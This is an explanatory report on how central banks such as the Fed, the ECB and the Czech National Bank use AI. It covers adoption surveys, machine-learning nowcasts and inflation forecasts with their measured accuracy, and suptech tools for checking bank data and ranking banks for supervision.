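# Objectives, oversight and accountability of AI used inside central banks

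## What does a central bank do, and how much of that work now uses AI?

A central bank is a public institution that manages a currency. It issues the money, sets the interest rate that guides what households and firms pay to borrow, and in many countries oversees commercial banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States, and the European Central Bank (ECB) serves the 21 countries that use the euro. Central bank staff now do part of their work with artificial intelligence (AI). They use it to estimate how fast the economy is growing, to check the reports banks file, and to search and draft documents. An error in such a system can affect a mortgage rate or an order to a bank, so it matters what goal the builders gave the system, who checks it and who answers for the result.

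### Three jobs, and who decides

A central bank's best-known job is setting interest rates. It steers the rate on very short loans between banks, largely through the interest it pays on money that banks keep with it, and other rates tend to follow. When it raises its rate, loans cost more, people and firms spend less, and prices usually rise more slowly. The full effect can take a year or more, so the people who set the rate have to act on a forecast, which uses last month's prices as only one of its inputs.

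A central bank's mandate is the set of goals the law gives it. In the Federal Reserve Act, Congress directs the Fed to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Economists usually shorten this to a "dual mandate" for jobs and prices, since moderate long-term rates tend to come with stable prices. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, by contrast, puts price stability first among the ECB's goals, and the ECB supports the Union's general economic policies only where doing so does not endanger it. The ECB's *AI adoption in Europe* (2026) describes the purpose of price stability as preserving the purchasing power of the euro.

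Committees set interest rates at both the Fed and the ECB. The Fed's is the Federal Open Market Committee, whose voters are the seven members of the Board of Governors in Washington, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven regional presidents, who take turns. The ECB's is the Governing Council, made up of the six members of the ECB's Executive Board and the governors of the euro countries' national central banks. Staff economists at both banks forecast growth and inflation, estimate the effects of different rate paths, and brief the members before a meeting. The members can and do disagree with the forecast.

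Bank supervisors look at one bank at a time and judge whether it could survive losses. They check whether it has enough capital (the owners' money, which takes losses first), enough cash to pay depositors who leave, and managers who know what risks they run. They work from regulatory returns, board papers, loan files and interviews. The Fed supervises companies that own banks, and also the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. Examiners at the regional Reserve Banks do most of the daily work, under authority delegated by the Board of Governors.

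A 2013 EU regulation gave the ECB the task of supervising banks in the euro area, to keep those banks safe and the financial system stable. The ECB supervises the largest banks directly. Its Supervisory Board, which includes ECB officials and national supervisors, drafts the decisions. The Governing Council then adopts them, normally by not objecting within a set time.

A central bank's third job, producing statistics and forecasts, supports the other two. Central banks collect figures on loans, deposits, payments and securities, and their statisticians spend much of their time finding mistakes in them. Other figures come late from national statistical offices, which publish the first official estimate of growth weeks after the quarter ends and may revise it more than once. Before the official figures appear, central bank staff make a nowcast, an estimate of the present or very recent state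 of the economy.

### From decision trees to AI agents

The older AI in central banks is machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. A hand-written rule for spotting suspicious payments might flag every transfer above ten million dollars. A machine learning system learns from past payments what normal traffic looks like and flags payments that differ. Economists at the Bank of Canada built a framework of this kind for payment systems. Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, cite it as an example of how AI can help detect fraud. Their paper was written for the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central bank statisticians at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Swiss-based institution through which central banks cooperate.

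A decision tree, one of the simplest forms of machine learning, is a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. A statistician could use one to catch errors in the figures that banks send in every quarter; Araujo and colleagues list the detection of such outliers among the uses that central banks reported. Given past returns with the wrong figures marked, a program might build a tree that first tests whether a bank's mortgage lending has changed by more than 40% since last quarter. If not, the program accepts the figure. If so, it tests whether the bank's total assets have changed by a similar amount. If they have, the bank may have bought a competitor. If they have not, someone probably misplaced a digit. The program chooses the 40% threshold itself, because at each step it picks the test and threshold that best separate wrong figures from right ones in the past data.

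A single decision tree tends to fit chance patterns in its data. A random forest reduces this problem by growing hundreds of trees, each from a random sample of past cases and with a random selection of variables available at each test, then averaging their predictions or taking a majority vote. Because the trees make different errors, those errors partly cancel. A forest is harder to interpret than a single tree, which a statistician can follow on paper.

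Language models can read, classify and write text. Developers train them on very large amounts of it, at first by having the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage. Surveys often use the wider term "generative AI", which also covers systems that produce images, audio or video. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) use language models to compare bond prospectuses with bank capital rules and to rank possible divergences for a supervisor to consider.

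An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps by itself. For an economist at a central bank, an agent might fetch the new inflation release, update the database, rerun the forecasting model, detect that the definition of one series has changed, and draft a note on the result. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms said they were adopting agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots. The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports the Cambridge group's view that regulators must adopt agents too, to match the systems they oversee.

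### What central banks report about their own use

Araujo and colleagues describe the fullest public survey of central banks. The Irving Fisher Committee collected answers from 60 jurisdictions between September and November 2024. Of these, 48% were in Europe, 28% in Asia and Oceania, 18% in the Americas and 6% in Africa. Respondents included the United States, the European Union and the BIS.

The committee asked institutions how much they had formally discussed AI and machine learning for their own internal use. A third (33%) answered "extensively", 62% "moderately" and 5% not at all. Asked how important the subject was to their strategic goals over the next two years, 45% chose high priority and 13% low. When asked whether they were actually using generative AI, 88% said yes, mostly to produce text and code.

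Only about a quarter of respondents had several AI applications in regular production. The rest had a few in production, or pilots, or nothing. Araujo and colleagues in one place describe the quarter as a share of all AI projects, but the survey question was about each institution's overall state of adoption, so the figure is better read as a share of institutions. *IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML* (Naudon, 2025), which Naudon presented to a workshop in Rome as the committee's chair, also contrasts wide use of generative AI with applications that "remain limited".

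Economic modelling and sentiment analysis (scoring texts by how optimistic or gloomy they are) made up 32% of the reported uses. Searching for and producing information, including with chatbots, made up 30%, and work on data, such as outlier detection, made up 22%. Respondents expected the largest effects in cyber security, statistics and research, and milder ones in the core policy jobs. AI had thus entered central banks mainly through the third job, which provides information for the other two. The committee specialises in statistics, which may have tilted the answers somewhat in that direction.

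That was two years ago, a long time in this technology. Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (2026), published in the same series of reports on 28 October 2026, attributes the growing interest in AI to its potential to support many central bank activities. A BIS survey, reported in 2026 on the *Artificial intelligence* news page of the trade publication Central Banking, found that adoption was widespread, that OpenAI's models were the most popular, and that worries about cyber security and privacy continued.

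Central Banking's *AI surges as focus for strategic planning* reports that half of 44 central banks called AI a "key goal" of their strategic plans in 2026, up from 30.8% a year earlier. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, economics departments rated AI's effect on their work at an average of three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* found that most economics departments in a sample of 31 banks still forecast with traditional models and now add machine learning to them.

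The Cambridge survey, which 130 central banks and other financial authorities answered between October 2025 and January 2026, suggests lower adoption. Of the respondents, 48% said they were still "exploring" AI or not engaged with it at all, 33% were piloting it and 18% were scaling it up. OpenAI was again the most common supplier, with 48% of the authorities using its models, and this reliance raises its own questions of responsibility. Another 24% used no foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that developers use to build other applications.

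These figures cover more than central banks. Of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge group's sample, 60 were central banks. The others included securities, insurance and consumer protection regulators and some ministries. A third of the authorities in advanced economies had reached the scaling stage or beyond, compared with only 10% of those in emerging and developing economies, which supplied 79 of the 130 answers. A sample with more European central banks, such as the Irving Fisher Committee's, could well have produced a higher figure even if actual adoption were the same.

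### Why 61% can report no meaningful support

The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF) is a think tank that works with central banks and public investors. Its *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* reports that 61% of central banks said in 2025 that AI was not yet supporting their operations in any meaningful way. This appears to contradict the other findings. Growth in AI use cannot explain the difference, because the survey in which 88% reported using generative AI came first.

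The survey's result mostly reflects the function OMFIF studied, reserve management, which is the investment of a central bank's foreign currency, gold and other reserves. This is a small and closely guarded part of the bank. Its staff may need to sell assets within hours to defend the currency, and a leak or a bad trade has political consequences. The reserve managers who did use AI mostly used it to scan market news, flag anomalies and summarise reports.

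The wording of the survey questions also affects the results. OMFIF asked "How is artificial intelligence supporting your operations?", and the 61% said only that it gave no *meaningful* support. The Irving Fisher Committee asked whether anyone in the institution was using generative AI, so a single team with a chatbot licence would be enough for a yes. A central bank's economists might write code with a language model while its statisticians test a random forest and its reserve managers occasionally use AI to draft a news summary. That bank could truthfully tell the Irving Fisher Committee that it uses generative AI, tell the Cambridge group that it is piloting, and tell OMFIF that AI gives its operations no meaningful support.

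NDTV's *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar* presented findings from two separate sources together. The 61% comes from OMFIF's Global Public Investor survey. The observation that the heaviest users of AI were also the most worried about it came from conversations in a working group of ten central banks that manage roughly $6.5 trillion.

Answers from other departments support the explanation by function. In Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management*, 19 of 48 central banks (39.6%) said in 2026 that their risk departments did not use AI at all. Reserve managers expected AI to change their work to a "moderate extent" over the next twelve months, according to Central Banking's *Managers predict moderate AI impact on reserves*. This is a forecast, so it does not show that the 61% has fallen.

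### What the surveys cannot show

All of these figures are self-reported. The Cambridge group notes that participation was voluntary, that organisations more engaged with AI may have been more likely to answer, and that reported maturity reflects respondents' unverified perceptions. Self-reporting probably overstates adoption, but it can also understate it, because the official who fills in a questionnaire may not know that colleagues paste drafts into a public chatbot, and has little reason to mention it even if they do know.

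Percentages of respondents also hide differences in scale. The Fed and the central bank of a small island state count equally, and a bank can answer "yes" whether it has two enthusiasts or two thousand daily users. Comparing the 2024 survey with the Cambridge one cannot measure growth, because the respondents and the answer categories both changed. Central Banking's yearly questions are better for measuring growth, but with 44 respondents, a few new participants could shift the result by several percentage points.

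The largest gap in the evidence concerns AI's effects. A bank can report that a nowcasting model is "in production" without reporting how accurate it is, whether the rate-setters ever see its output, or whether they would have decided differently without it. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of the authorities said they found the value of their own AI difficult to measure.

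## How well does machine learning forecast growth and inflation?

Forecasting is the easiest use of AI for a central bank to check, because anyone can compare the forecast with the official figure once it is published. On past data, machine learning often beats older methods by a modest margin. In a live test at the Czech National Bank it matched the bank's economists, but during the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023 its forecasts were badly wrong, as were those of nearly every other method.

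### Why economists have to estimate the present

Growth usually means growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services an economy produces. Official GDP figures come late, so a committee that meets in mid-February has none for the current quarter and only a first estimate for the previous one. Its staff also have monthly indicators, but these arrive on different dates, so they might have a business survey for January, retail sales for December and foreign trade only for November. Economists call this the ragged edge of the data. Staff who waited for every series to reach the same month before using that month's data would leave out the most recent figures.

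Some central banks also collect more timely data. In *Governor's Lecture at MIT*, Aleš Michl (2026), governor of the Czech National Bank, describes an index that the bank builds from electricity consumption, motorway tolls and Google searches for unemployment benefits. The bank has gone further than most in publishing how its machine learning performs.

The standard nowcasting tool is the dynamic factor model. It starts from the observation that dozens of indicators rise and fall together, presumably because a few common forces, such as the business cycle, drive them. Nobody can observe such a force (the "factor") directly, so the model infers it from the indicators. The simplest version has two equations:

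*indicator = loading × factor + noise*

*factor this month = persistence × factor last month + shock*

The loading measures how strongly an indicator responds to the factor, and the program estimates it from past data. A procedure called the Kalman filter then updates the factor, and with it the growth nowcast, whenever a new figure comes out. A series with no new figure contributes nothing until one arrives, so the method can handle the ragged edge.

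A data release changes the nowcast only through its surprise, which is the difference between the published figure and the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicted that industrial production would rise by 0.2%, and it fell by 0.3%. The surprise is minus 0.5 points. If the model gives this release a weight of 0.2, the growth nowcast drops by 0.1 points. If the model had predicted the 0.3% fall, the nowcast would not have changed.

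The New York Fed publishes nowcasts from a model of this type, and the Atlanta Fed publishes a rival called GDPNow. In October 2026, *Nowcasts and WEO, WSJ Forecasts* (Chinn, 2026) plotted both beside the International Monetary Fund's forecast and the average of a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

Not all refinements to factor models improve their forecasts. In *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models*, García-Albán and González-Astudillo (2026) tested sixteen combinations of four refinements on 25 US series. Only letting each indicator respond to the factor either at once or with a delay consistently improved forecasts of the central outcome, the whole range of outcomes and the extremes. Correcting for outliers, such as the extreme figures of 2020, did not improve the central forecast overall, and after the pandemic it made forecasts of unusually high growth worse.

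A standard factor model is also linear, so a two-point fall in a business survey always has twice the effect of a one-point fall, whether in a boom or a crisis. Forests of decision trees do not assume linearity.

### How a quantile regression forest makes a forecast

The random forest in the previous section averages the predictions of many trees into one number. A quantile regression forest uses the same trees to produce a range of outcomes with a probability for each. Central bank economists have used it mainly to forecast inflation, where the risk of a bad outcome can matter as much as the most likely outcome.

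To forecast inflation six months ahead, an economist pairs the indicators for each past month with the inflation rate six months later. The program builds decision trees from these pairs. Each tree repeatedly splits the past months, for instance by whether producer prices rose by more than some threshold, until they are in small groups called leaves. A quantile regression forest keeps every inflation outcome in each leaf, while an ordinary forest needs only the average.

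The program then runs today's indicators through each tree and records which past months are in the leaf where they land. A past month that shares a leaf with today in many trees gets a large weight, because it resembled the present in many respects. Suppose there are four trees, and in each one today's indicators land in a leaf with two past months. That makes eight places in all:

| Past month | Places (of eight) | Weight | Inflation six months later | Running total of weights |
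|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12.5% | 1% | 12.5% |
| B | 2 | 25% | 2% | 37.5% |
| C | 4 | 50% | 2.5% | 87.5% |
| D | 1 | 12.5% | 7% | 100% |

The last column first reaches 50% at month C, so the median forecast is 2.5%. The 10th percentile is 1%, and the 90th is 7%. A rate-setter given only the median would think inflation was close to a 2% target, and would not learn that one of the most similar past months came before a burst of 7% inflation. A real forest has hundreds of trees and far more past months, so the steps between outcomes are much smaller.

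The method's main weakness is that the forest can only reweight past outcomes, so no forecast from the trees in this example can exceed 7%.

### Forests for inflation

In *Density Forecasts of Inflation* (2025), Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes built a forest of this kind for euro area inflation. It beat a linear model that also predicts percentiles, but mostly for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. The gain was smaller for headline inflation, which includes them. The forest's median forecasts also moved closely with the ECB's published forecasts, which contain staff judgement. The staff may already have been allowing for some effects that a linear model leaves out.

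The Czech Republic has its own currency and imports much of its inflation. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors include Michl, adapts the euro area forest to the country using 72 indicators, including German business confidence and gas futures, from May 2002 to September 2025. They trained the forest on data up to December 2010 and made a forecast, then moved forward one month at a time, retraining and forecasting again, until the end of the sample.

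Their new idea is to use a weighted average of the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, instead of the median, in the last step, which turns a range of outcomes into a single number. They recalculate the weights each month, choosing those that would have produced the smallest squared errors over a recent twelve-month window, with the latest errors counting most. If inflation keeps coming in above the median, weight shifts to the higher percentiles. The median must keep between 30% and 50% of the weight, and the 10th and 90th percentiles can have no more than 15% each. In the worked example, the most upward-tilted weights these limits allow would raise the forecast from 2.5% to 3.1%.

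The table gives the root mean squared errors of the forecasts for monthly headline inflation, in percentage points. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count disproportionately. Choosing a loss function involves deciding whether they should.

| Months ahead | Forest, median | Forest, moving weights | Best simple benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.710 (autoregression) |
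| 6 | 0.708 | 0.661 | 0.715 (random walk) |
| 9 | 0.748 | 0.712 | 0.753 (autoregression) |
| 12 | 0.707 | 0.662 | 0.659 (linear percentile models) |

The benchmarks are simple. The autoregression predicts inflation from its last three values, and the random walk repeats the last one. With moving weights, the forest beats the best benchmark by 5% to 8% at three horizons and matches it at twelve months. Only the six-month gain was statistically significant at the 5% level.

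The forest's plain median does worse. It is less accurate than the autoregression at three months and the linear percentile models at twelve, so much of the improvement comes from the moving weights. The same reweighting could be applied to the linear models, which also produce percentiles, but Blaha and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also tested three weighting schemes and kept the one that did best over the test period, which probably overstates its accuracy somewhat.

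The evidence for the forest is stronger on other measures of inflation. When forecasting annual headline inflation, the rate the public knows, six months ahead, the forest with moving weights had an error of 1.97 points, against 2.45 for the best benchmark. For monthly core inflation at the same horizon, its error was about 14% lower than the best benchmark's, though at three months the random walk did equally well. The euro area forest also did best on core inflation.

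Blaha and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each forecast among its inputs. An input's share is its average effect on the forecast across many combinations of the other inputs. At the height of the surge, inflation expectations accounted for most of the upper tail (the forecast of unusually high inflation), while commodity and energy prices contributed surprisingly little. Blaha and colleagues suspect that the surveys of expectations already reflected the news about energy. When two indicators move together, the method can attribute the effect of one to the other, so the researchers treat the shares as a description of the model and make no claim about causes. Governor Michl was less cautious at MIT, where he said that the forest is not a black box and shows where the risks come from.

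### A live test on Czech growth

Since 2023 the Czech National Bank has run a random forest in parallel with its economists to forecast growth, which gives better evidence than a test on past data. The bank's *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, a lecture Michl gave at Kyoto University, presents the results. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), both sides had the same data and made their forecasts on the same day. The economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgement, while the forest, which has 1,000 trees, ran without human intervention. The forest's average error for quarterly growth was 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the economists.

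A live test is valuable because nobody can tune a model to outcomes that have not happened yet, but this one covers at most about fifteen quarters, from the start of 2023 to the autumn of 2026. An average gap of 0.01 points adds up to only 0.15 points over that period. One luckier forecast from the forest could have closed that gap, so the result cannot show which side is better.

There are two more reasons for caution. If "all the bank's models" included the forest, the economists had its forecast when they made their own, so the two were bound to be close. The test period also contained no lockdown or financial crash, and in quiet years even a crude rule, such as repeating the last quarter's growth, may forecast fairly well. It would help to know that rule's error over the same quarters.

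Even so, a tie has practical value, because a single automatic model matched a process that takes a team of economists and a collection of models. Governor Michl says that "the judge remains human" for now, but he expects the model to outperform that process soon.

Before this tie, Czech studies had mixed results. Rusnák's *Nowcasting Czech GDP in real time* (2016) tested a dynamic factor model on the data available at each date from 2005 to 2012, before later revisions. The model was about as accurate as the central bank's own nowcasts, and an average of the two was better than either. *Forecasting Czech GDP using mixed frequency data models*, which covered 2005 to 2014, found that the bank was more accurate than the models at short horizons and about as accurate as the best of them at longer ones. Gawthorpe's *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (2021) reported that a random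 forest beat both the central bank and the finance ministry one step ahead. The live test did not repeat that result. The periods differ, so this is weak evidence, but models commonly do better on past data than in later use.

*Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024) compares several methods on Dutch GDP growth from 1992 to 2018. On average, the random forest was best at forecasting future quarters and nowcasting the current one. The dynamic factor model was best at backcasting, or estimating a quarter that has ended but has no official figure yet. This may be because most monthly indicators have been published by then, and their relationship to GDP is close to simple addition, which a linear model like this one handles well.

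### Turning text and prices into indicators

Language models can supply an input to a nowcast. Purchasing managers at companies answer a monthly survey about orders and output, and the results are published with a written commentary well before most official statistics for the same month. In de Bondt and Sun's *GDP nowcasting power of PMI news releases using ChatGPT*, a summary of their ECB working paper, ChatGPT scores how strong activity sounds in these news releases. Adding the scores improved nowcasts of euro area growth. Tests like this are open to look-ahead leakage, because ChatGPT may have learned in training how the economy turned out after an old release.

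The Czech National Bank has used language models to classify supermarket products. Its staff collect millions of prices from online shops, but to use a price in an inflation nowcast they need to know which category of the consumer basket the product belongs to. Shops' own categories can differ from the basket's, so baby food may be listed under "children" instead of food. *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* describes how staff turned the names of thousands of Tesco products into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. They then matched each product to the nearest category. For example, the embedding for "butter" is close to the one for "oils and fats" and far from the one for "mobile phones".

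The matches agreed with Tesco's own listing for 99.7% of products in the broadest categories and 80.1% in the most detailed. Agreement is an imperfect test because the staff hope to improve on Tesco's listing. But sorting could still improve a lot. The bank notes that Poland's nowcasters use only 25% of the online price data they collect, and Austria's use 13%.

In 2025, Koyuncu and colleagues at the BIS instead used a general-purpose model for time series. It learns from many series at once, much as a language model learns from many texts, and can then forecast a series without special training on it. This appeals to central banks because a single country's quarterly data may contain only about a hundred observations.

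### Calm years, the pandemic and the surge

In early 2025 the Czech National Bank reported an experiment in which its staff asked two language models, OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2, to forecast Czech inflation one year ahead. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) established that this was only an experiment, after a TikTok video spread the claim that the bank was going to forecast inflation with ChatGPT. For each quarter from 2019, staff told the models to assume that they had no later information. The table compares the language models' errors with those of market analysts and of the bank's core model, again as root mean squared errors in percentage points.

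| Forecaster | Stable inflation (2020 to early 2021) | High inflation (mid-2021 to early 2023) | Return to target (mid-2023 to late 2024) | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 1.09 | 7.94 | 1.81 | 5.28 |
| Grok 2 | 0.50 | 9.05 | 3.45 | 6.19 |
| Market analysts | 0.96 | 9.99 | 2.31 | 6.63 |
| Bank's core model | 0.79 | 8.41 | 0.50 | 5.48 |

Over the whole period o1 ranks first, and the Czech National Bank called it the most accurate. But the core model was more accurate than o1 both when inflation was stable and when it was returning to target. The overall ranking depends on the eight quarters of high inflation, which account for about 95% of o1's total squared error and 99% of the core model's. In those quarters o1 was off by about eight percentage points and the core model by a little more, so neither would have been much use to a rate-setter.

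Leakage makes even o1's small lead doubtful. The developers trained o1 after the surge, on text that probably discussed it at length, and telling the model to ignore later information does not remove that information. Given this advantage, it is odd that o1 still missed by so much.

The inflation forest also failed in these years. Blaha and colleagues show that annual inflation stayed within the forest's 90% range for most of the sample but rose above it during the surge. Czech inflation peaked at 18% in September 2022, and the forest had been trained on two decades of mostly low inflation. Linear models can in principle predict values beyond any in their data, but they did no better here.

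Since then, the months of high inflation have entered the training data and the forest's range has widened. Blaha and colleagues conclude that the model is now ready for another surge. Their evidence is a chart of how well the retrained forest fits the surge it was trained on, where a good fit is almost guaranteed. The next shock may also look quite different from that surge.

Part of the forecast error came from events outside the Czech economy. The Czech National Bank's *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2021 forecasts* points out that the forecasts assumed broadly unchanged ECB policy. But the ECB began raising rates in July 2022, and the euro area's three-month market rate rose from below zero to 3% by early 2023. Russia's invasion of Ukraine added to the error. A model trained on earlier Czech data probably could not have anticipated the rate rises or the invasion.

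The forest's results provide little evidence of how well it forecasts growth in a crisis, because the Dutch sample ends before the pandemic and the Czech live test starts after it. Older tools have a poor record in crises. The ECB acknowledges that most models, including those it used for short-term forecasting, missed the timing and depth of the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis and then predicted too strong a recovery.

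An in-house model at the Federal Reserve Board instead estimates the probability that an economic event will happen within the next twelve months. This kind of forecast takes longer to check, because a 20% chance may have been right even if nothing happens. Staff would need many forecasts of around 20% to see whether the event followed about one time in five. If the event were a recession, they would have few cases to check against, since the United States has had only a handful in the past forty years.

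### How these forecasts reach the official projection

The evidence for machine learning is strongest for core inflation several months ahead, and for current-quarter growth when many indicators are available. Results from other countries are more mixed. Blaha and colleagues cite research in which random forests improved inflation forecasts in the Netherlands, India and Pakistan. They also cite a study of Japan in which a simpler linear method forecast better as inflation was accelerating, and one of Britain in which another linear method gave steadier forecasts. Random forests can react to noise when inflation is stable. A central bank would have to test a random forest on its own country's data to know whether it would help.

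The official projection usually covers two or three years. Besides being accurate, it must let rate-setters compare possible paths for the interest rate. According to the Czech National Bank's *CNB’s Forecasting and Policy Analyses System*, the projection must also give the public a coherent account of how today's policy fits the expected path of growth and inflation. A random forest does not provide such an account. It predicts by averaging outcomes that followed past policy, so it cannot show what a different interest rate would do.

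The Czech National Bank builds its main projection with a structural model called g3+, a set of equations for how households, firms and the central bank respond to one another. Nowcasts help set the starting point, and staff then adjust the result. The ECB also uses machine learning to supplement its core forecasting model. *Central banks’ macroeconomic forecasts*, a Czech National Bank survey of 22 central banks in 2023, found wide differences in the tools they use and in how openly they explain their decisions.

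Structural models also fail. From 2021 to 2023, the Czech National Bank's g3+ model made larger errors in forecasting inflation a year ahead than the models of the Bank of England, the ECB and the Swedish and Norwegian central banks. Michl recalls that in 2022 its forecasts implied raising the Czech interest rate from 7% to 8%, 9%, 10% or even higher. The board kept the rate at 7%, and inflation was back at 2% by February 2024. Michl treats this as proof that the model was wrong, although nobody can know what would have happened with a higher rate. In 2024 the bank commissioned reviews from three independent teams, whose main advice was to stop relying on one main model.

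At the Czech bank, the inflation forest is one input among several and is most useful for describing risks around the projection. Those risks still need interpretation. Blaha and colleagues found that the risk of high inflation was somewhat greater than before the pandemic, and advised against cutting interest rates too quickly. They also found that much of the risk came from fuel prices, which a central bank can hardly influence, and saw this as a reason policy need not be so tight.

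## What do bank supervisors use AI for?

Suptech, the technology that supervisors use to oversee banks, is hard to judge because supervisors, unlike forecasters, have no official figure to check a model against later. If a bank stays out of trouble after a model ranks it as risky and examiners visit, the model may have raised a false alarm, or the visit may have worked. Most publications on suptech describe what the tools do and give little evidence of how well they work.

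In a typical examination, a bank submits its figures and supervisors decide how closely to examine it. Examiners then read the bank's documents, inspect its loans, agree on a rating and write to the bank. Across different countries, supervisors have AI tools for almost every stage of this process. The harm from an error depends on the tool's task. If a search tool misses a document, an examiner who knows the bank may notice the gap. A ranking model that puts a weak bank among the safe ones can do more damage, because the bank then gets a lighter examination, which is less likely to reveal the mistake. If a language model drafts a wrong finding and nobody corrects it, the supervisor issues it as its own view, and the bank has to act on it or contest it.

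The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* (2025) lists 21 tools from the Board of Governors' supervision division. Six were in use, six were pilots, and the division was still developing or acquiring the other nine. These are the ones closest to an examination:

| Stage | Tool | What staff get from it | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Regulatory Data Analysis | The range in which a bank's figure would normally fall | In use since September 2024 |
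| Data intake | Anomaly Detection | Suggested messages about doubtful figures | In use since December 2022 |
| Risk ranking | Risk Rating Model – Community Banks | Risk tiers that help set how intensively to examine each bank | In use since October 2023 |
| Risk ranking | Risk Rating Model | High, moderate and low risk tiers | Pilot since October 2019 |
| Document review | Bank Examiner Search Engine | The documents an examiner asks for | In use since June 2025 |
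| Rating | Bank Exam Quality Control, Models 1 and 2 | Model results for use in quality control | In development |
| Letter | Document Summarization Statistics | Length of letters and frequency of financial terms | In use since December 2024 |
| Letter | Writing Quality Analysis Model | A score for consistency of style | In development |

### Checking the figures

A US bank files a "call report" every quarter, with its balance sheet, income and bad loans. The Fed's data analysis tool uses the past pattern of a bank's figures to predict percentiles for the new ones, and an analyst compares these with what the bank reported. If the tool predicts deposits between $400 million and $460 million and the bank reports $4.3 billion, the analyst would probably ask about a misplaced digit. The anomaly detection tool helps the analyst write that question by finding messages that staff sent about similar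 problems and suggesting wording for a new one.

Other central banks look for errors with isolation forests. The program builds many trees, each by picking a variable and a threshold at random, splitting the records in two, and repeating this until each record is alone. Unusual records take fewer splits to separate because they have fewer near neighbours, so the average number of splits across the trees measures how unusual a record is. Unlike an ordinary decision tree, this method doesn't need people to mark past errors first.

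Germany's Bundesbank tested isolation forests and other methods against outliers that people had found by hand. Araujo, Doerr and colleagues report in *Online annex for “Artificial intelligence in central banking”* that several methods worked well, especially once experts had reviewed the flagged records and fed their verdicts back into the program. That project concerned euro area statistics, but supervisors also need to find suspect records in their data. Brazil's central bank uses machine learning to check its register of loans, according to the International Finance Corporation's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enhance Credit Data Quality*.

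In the euro area, checked figures are stored in Agora, a single store for the data that ECB and national supervisors use. Searching it used to require some programming. PostTrade 360, a trade publication, summarised an article in which Elizabeth McCaul of the ECB's Supervisory Board explained how generative AI removes that requirement. A supervisor types a question in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a script that searches the data. A script that picks the wrong date or counts a subsidiary twice can still return a plausible number. Supervisors who cannot program need the tool most, but they are also the least able to find such a mistake by reading the script.

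### Deciding which banks to look at

The Fed's community bank model has the most direct effect on examinations of any tool in the inventory. Community banks are small, mostly local lenders, and the Fed examines some more intensively than others. The model sorts them into risk tiers using their call reports and a companion report of financial ratios. The Fed says the model is meant to improve the existing tiers and tailor "examination intensity". The Fed uses the second model, still a pilot after six years, to look for factors that may predict whether a bank will suffer an "adverse outcome". It counts neither model as high-impact AI.

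Both may be simpler than the label "AI" suggests, because the inventory describes their output only as statistical methods that help select a model's variables. An ordinary formula could then do the ranking. The Fed's pilot for spotting banks with unusual business is more clearly machine learning. It uses a random forest to find lines in the call report that distinguish banks on internal lists of "novel activities", then looks for other banks that resemble them.

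Brazil's central bank has had an early-warning system since the end of 2010. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, explain that the system can raise an alert when a bank looks unusual compared with its own past, for instance because its capital has dropped sharply but is still above the legal minimum. The system also compares the bank with similar banks and checks its reports for inconsistencies, such as branch deposits that do not add up to the total for the whole bank. Analysts in a monitoring unit describe the concern and any research on it, and notify the supervisors responsible for the bank, who decide how to respond. The response may be anything from an email to a visit.

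The ECB's GABI generates and optimises regression models on a large scale, according to PostTrade 360. A regression is an equation that relates an outcome, such as loan losses, to several inputs, such as unemployment and house prices. An analyst studying what drives losses at a group of banks might try a dozen combinations of inputs by hand, while a program can try thousands. With that many equations, some will fit past data by luck, so analysts need to test the best-fitting one on data that wasn't used to choose it.

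Figures from banks also arrive late, so supervisors watch the news. *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (Hoppe, 2025), an article in the ECB's newsletter, describes Delphi, a platform that combines market indicators with news about banks. The ECB was still working on it in May 2025 and planned to add alerts from social media. The BIS Innovation Hub, which builds prototypes with central banks, ran a project called Ellipse that matched names in news reports with supervisors' watchlists and flagged the relevant articles. The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) reports early results suggesting that this can alert supervisors sooner than traditional channels, but does not give how much sooner or how many of the alerts are false.

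The number of false alerts depends partly on a tool's settings. *Suptech tools for prudential supervision and their use during the pandemic* (Beerman, Prenio and Zamil, 2021) reviewed 71 tools from 20 jurisdictions and found that choosing the settings was one of the obstacles to suptech. If they are too strict, the tool misses problems, and if they are too loose, it overwhelms supervisors with irrelevant ones.

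### Reading the bank's documents

Once supervisors have picked a bank, someone has to read its policies, board papers and audit reports. More than half of the 71 tools dealt mainly with text and other qualitative information, which suggests that this reading is a large part of the job.

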